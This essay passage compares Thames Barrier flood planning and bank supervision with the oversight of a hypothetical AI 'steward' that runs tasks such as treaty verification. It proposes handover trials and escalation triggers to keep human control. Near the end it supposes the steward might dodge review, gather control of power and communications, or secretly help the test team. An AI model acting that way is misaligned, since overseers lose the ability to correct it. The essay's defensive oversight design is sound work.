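London's flood engineers have built lead time into their plans more thoroughly than bank supervisors have. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates near Woolwich, closes against high tides and North Sea storm surges. A major change to the Thames defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024). In the early 2000s, planners therefore began studying what should follow the barrier, which led to the Thames Estuary 2100 plan.

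*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* sets out the method in a diagram. Planners first choose the level of an indicator, such as sea level, at which new defences must be in place. They extend the recorded trend to estimate when the sea will reach that level, then subtract the time needed for planning and construction. This gives the latest date for a decision, which they move earlier to allow for error in the trend.

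This is the lead-time formula for a quantity that rises steadily instead of doubling. If the sea rose 5 millimetres a year and the work took 30 years, planners would have to decide when the water was 15 centimetres below the critical level. At 10 millimetres a year, they would have to decide when it was 30 centimetres below it.

The Thames Estuary plan tracks ten indicators, ranging from sea level and river flows to people and property, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The measurements help determine when to build, but they are taken on fixed dates even if the indicators have changed little.

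The first full update, in 2023, moved two deadlines. The agency must now raise the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065, because the sea is rising faster. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also brings forward the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The new arrangement must work by 2070, so the agency now allows 30 years instead of 20. It also raised the planning time for defences downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15. A review can therefore show that people need to decide sooner because the work will take longer than they expected, even when the danger is no nearer.

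The new dates may already be too late. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. The IET, an engineering body, put the cost at £20 billion or more in its account of the same article. The dates in the table are calculated by subtraction.

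| New barrier needed by | Latest decision if the work takes 20 years | Latest decision if the work takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |

In the worst case, which rests on what officials told a newspaper, the deadline passed six years before the report appeared. The 2023 plan gives 2070. The cause involves wear as well as the height of the water. Brand and Haigh explain that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. In its 2021 review, the agency had acknowledged that it needed to understand future closures better. Raising the upstream defences would allow the operators to let higher tides through and close the gates less often, leaving more time for the larger decision.

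Drafters could copy the plan's structure, but they would have to schedule checks more often. The plan's five-year interval is between a sixth and a quarter of the Thames lead time. If a steward's reviewers needed twelve months to respond, the equivalent interval would be two to three months. Overseers would also face two problems that the Thames planners do not, because their measurements would depend on who took them and they would need the steward's help to respond.

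### When people can no longer act on the review

For a steward, the last part of the lead time, handing the work back, may be by far the longest. Suppose a steward verifies arms treaties, and its overseers need one month to detect a change, three months to review the mandate and eight months to hand the work back to human inspectors, for a total of twelve months. As experienced inspectors retire and nobody trains replacements, the handover takes longer. After some years it might take 32 months, bringing the total to three years.

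The threshold should fall as the handover slows. If the number of sites the steward controls doubles every two years, a twelve-month response allows a threshold at 71% of the dangerous level, and a three-year response allows only 35%. A threshold that was safe when parliament wrote the mandate would become unsafe as the handover slowed, even if nobody changed it and the steward did nothing wrong. If people lost the skill entirely, no threshold would leave enough time. Parliament could still vote to end the mandate after the trigger fired, but the vote would have no practical effect.

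A review that came too late for people to correct the arrangement would do more damage than any other delay. If the arrangement still works, people can correct it even after a late review. Supervisors who closed a bank too late cost the insurance fund money, but they could still close the next one.

The bank record offers only a little evidence on lost skill. FDIC officials told GAO that state regulators had closed few banks since the crisis of the 1980s and 1990s and could not draw on recent experience, which made the steps set out in the law more useful. Regulators still dealt with the 157 banks that failed in 2010. They had a written procedure, and a specialist FDIC division managed the closures. People who had handed a whole field to a steward might have neither, and written instructions would not teach them a skill such as inspecting a missile factory.

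Reviewers can lose the power to act even if they keep the skill to judge when they should. A supervisor can close a bank against its managers' wishes because the supervisor does not depend on the bank and courts will enforce the order. The Environment Agency has kept every option for the barrier open until it has to choose. People reviewing a steward would need the same independence, with control of its power supply, its communications and the officials who carry out its directives. If they let the steward take these over one at a time, each transfer might look like a minor gain in efficiency.

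Reviewers could easily miss either loss if they judged the steward by its results. Good results, like a bank's capital, can stay strong while the arrangement beneath them weakens. Treaties would hold and hospitals would run well while people were forgetting how to do the work. A refusal to obey an order would be an unmistakable sign, but it would come last. Earlier signs would include fewer trained staff, more systems that only the steward can operate, and unresolved warnings from inspectors.

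The most direct indicator is the handover time itself, but a yearly week without the steward would be too short to measure it. Each year, an independent body could choose one of the steward's tasks at random, give it to a human team at short notice and record how long the team took to reach an acceptable standard. If the mandate's other thresholds assumed an eight-month handover, a result above six months could trigger a review. The steward might try to avoid that review, but the obvious way would be to keep people well trained, much as banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the tripwires. It could also cheat by secretly helping the team, so the trial should run on systems it cannot reach.

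Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open warnings suggest a second trigger. Any serious finding that the steward or its operators had not resolved within six months would go to parliament automatically, even if the inspectors did not want to pursue it. If inspectors only had to consider sending it there, the rule would have the same weakness as the FDIC's guidance.

If a trial shows that nobody can take over the steward's work, Parliament needs a response that does not depend on a takeover. It could hardly end the mandate that week, but it could stop the steward from acquiring further tasks and require part of the existing work to return to human teams until a later trial succeeded. Similarly, an undercapitalized bank must begin rebuilding its capital while it is still open.
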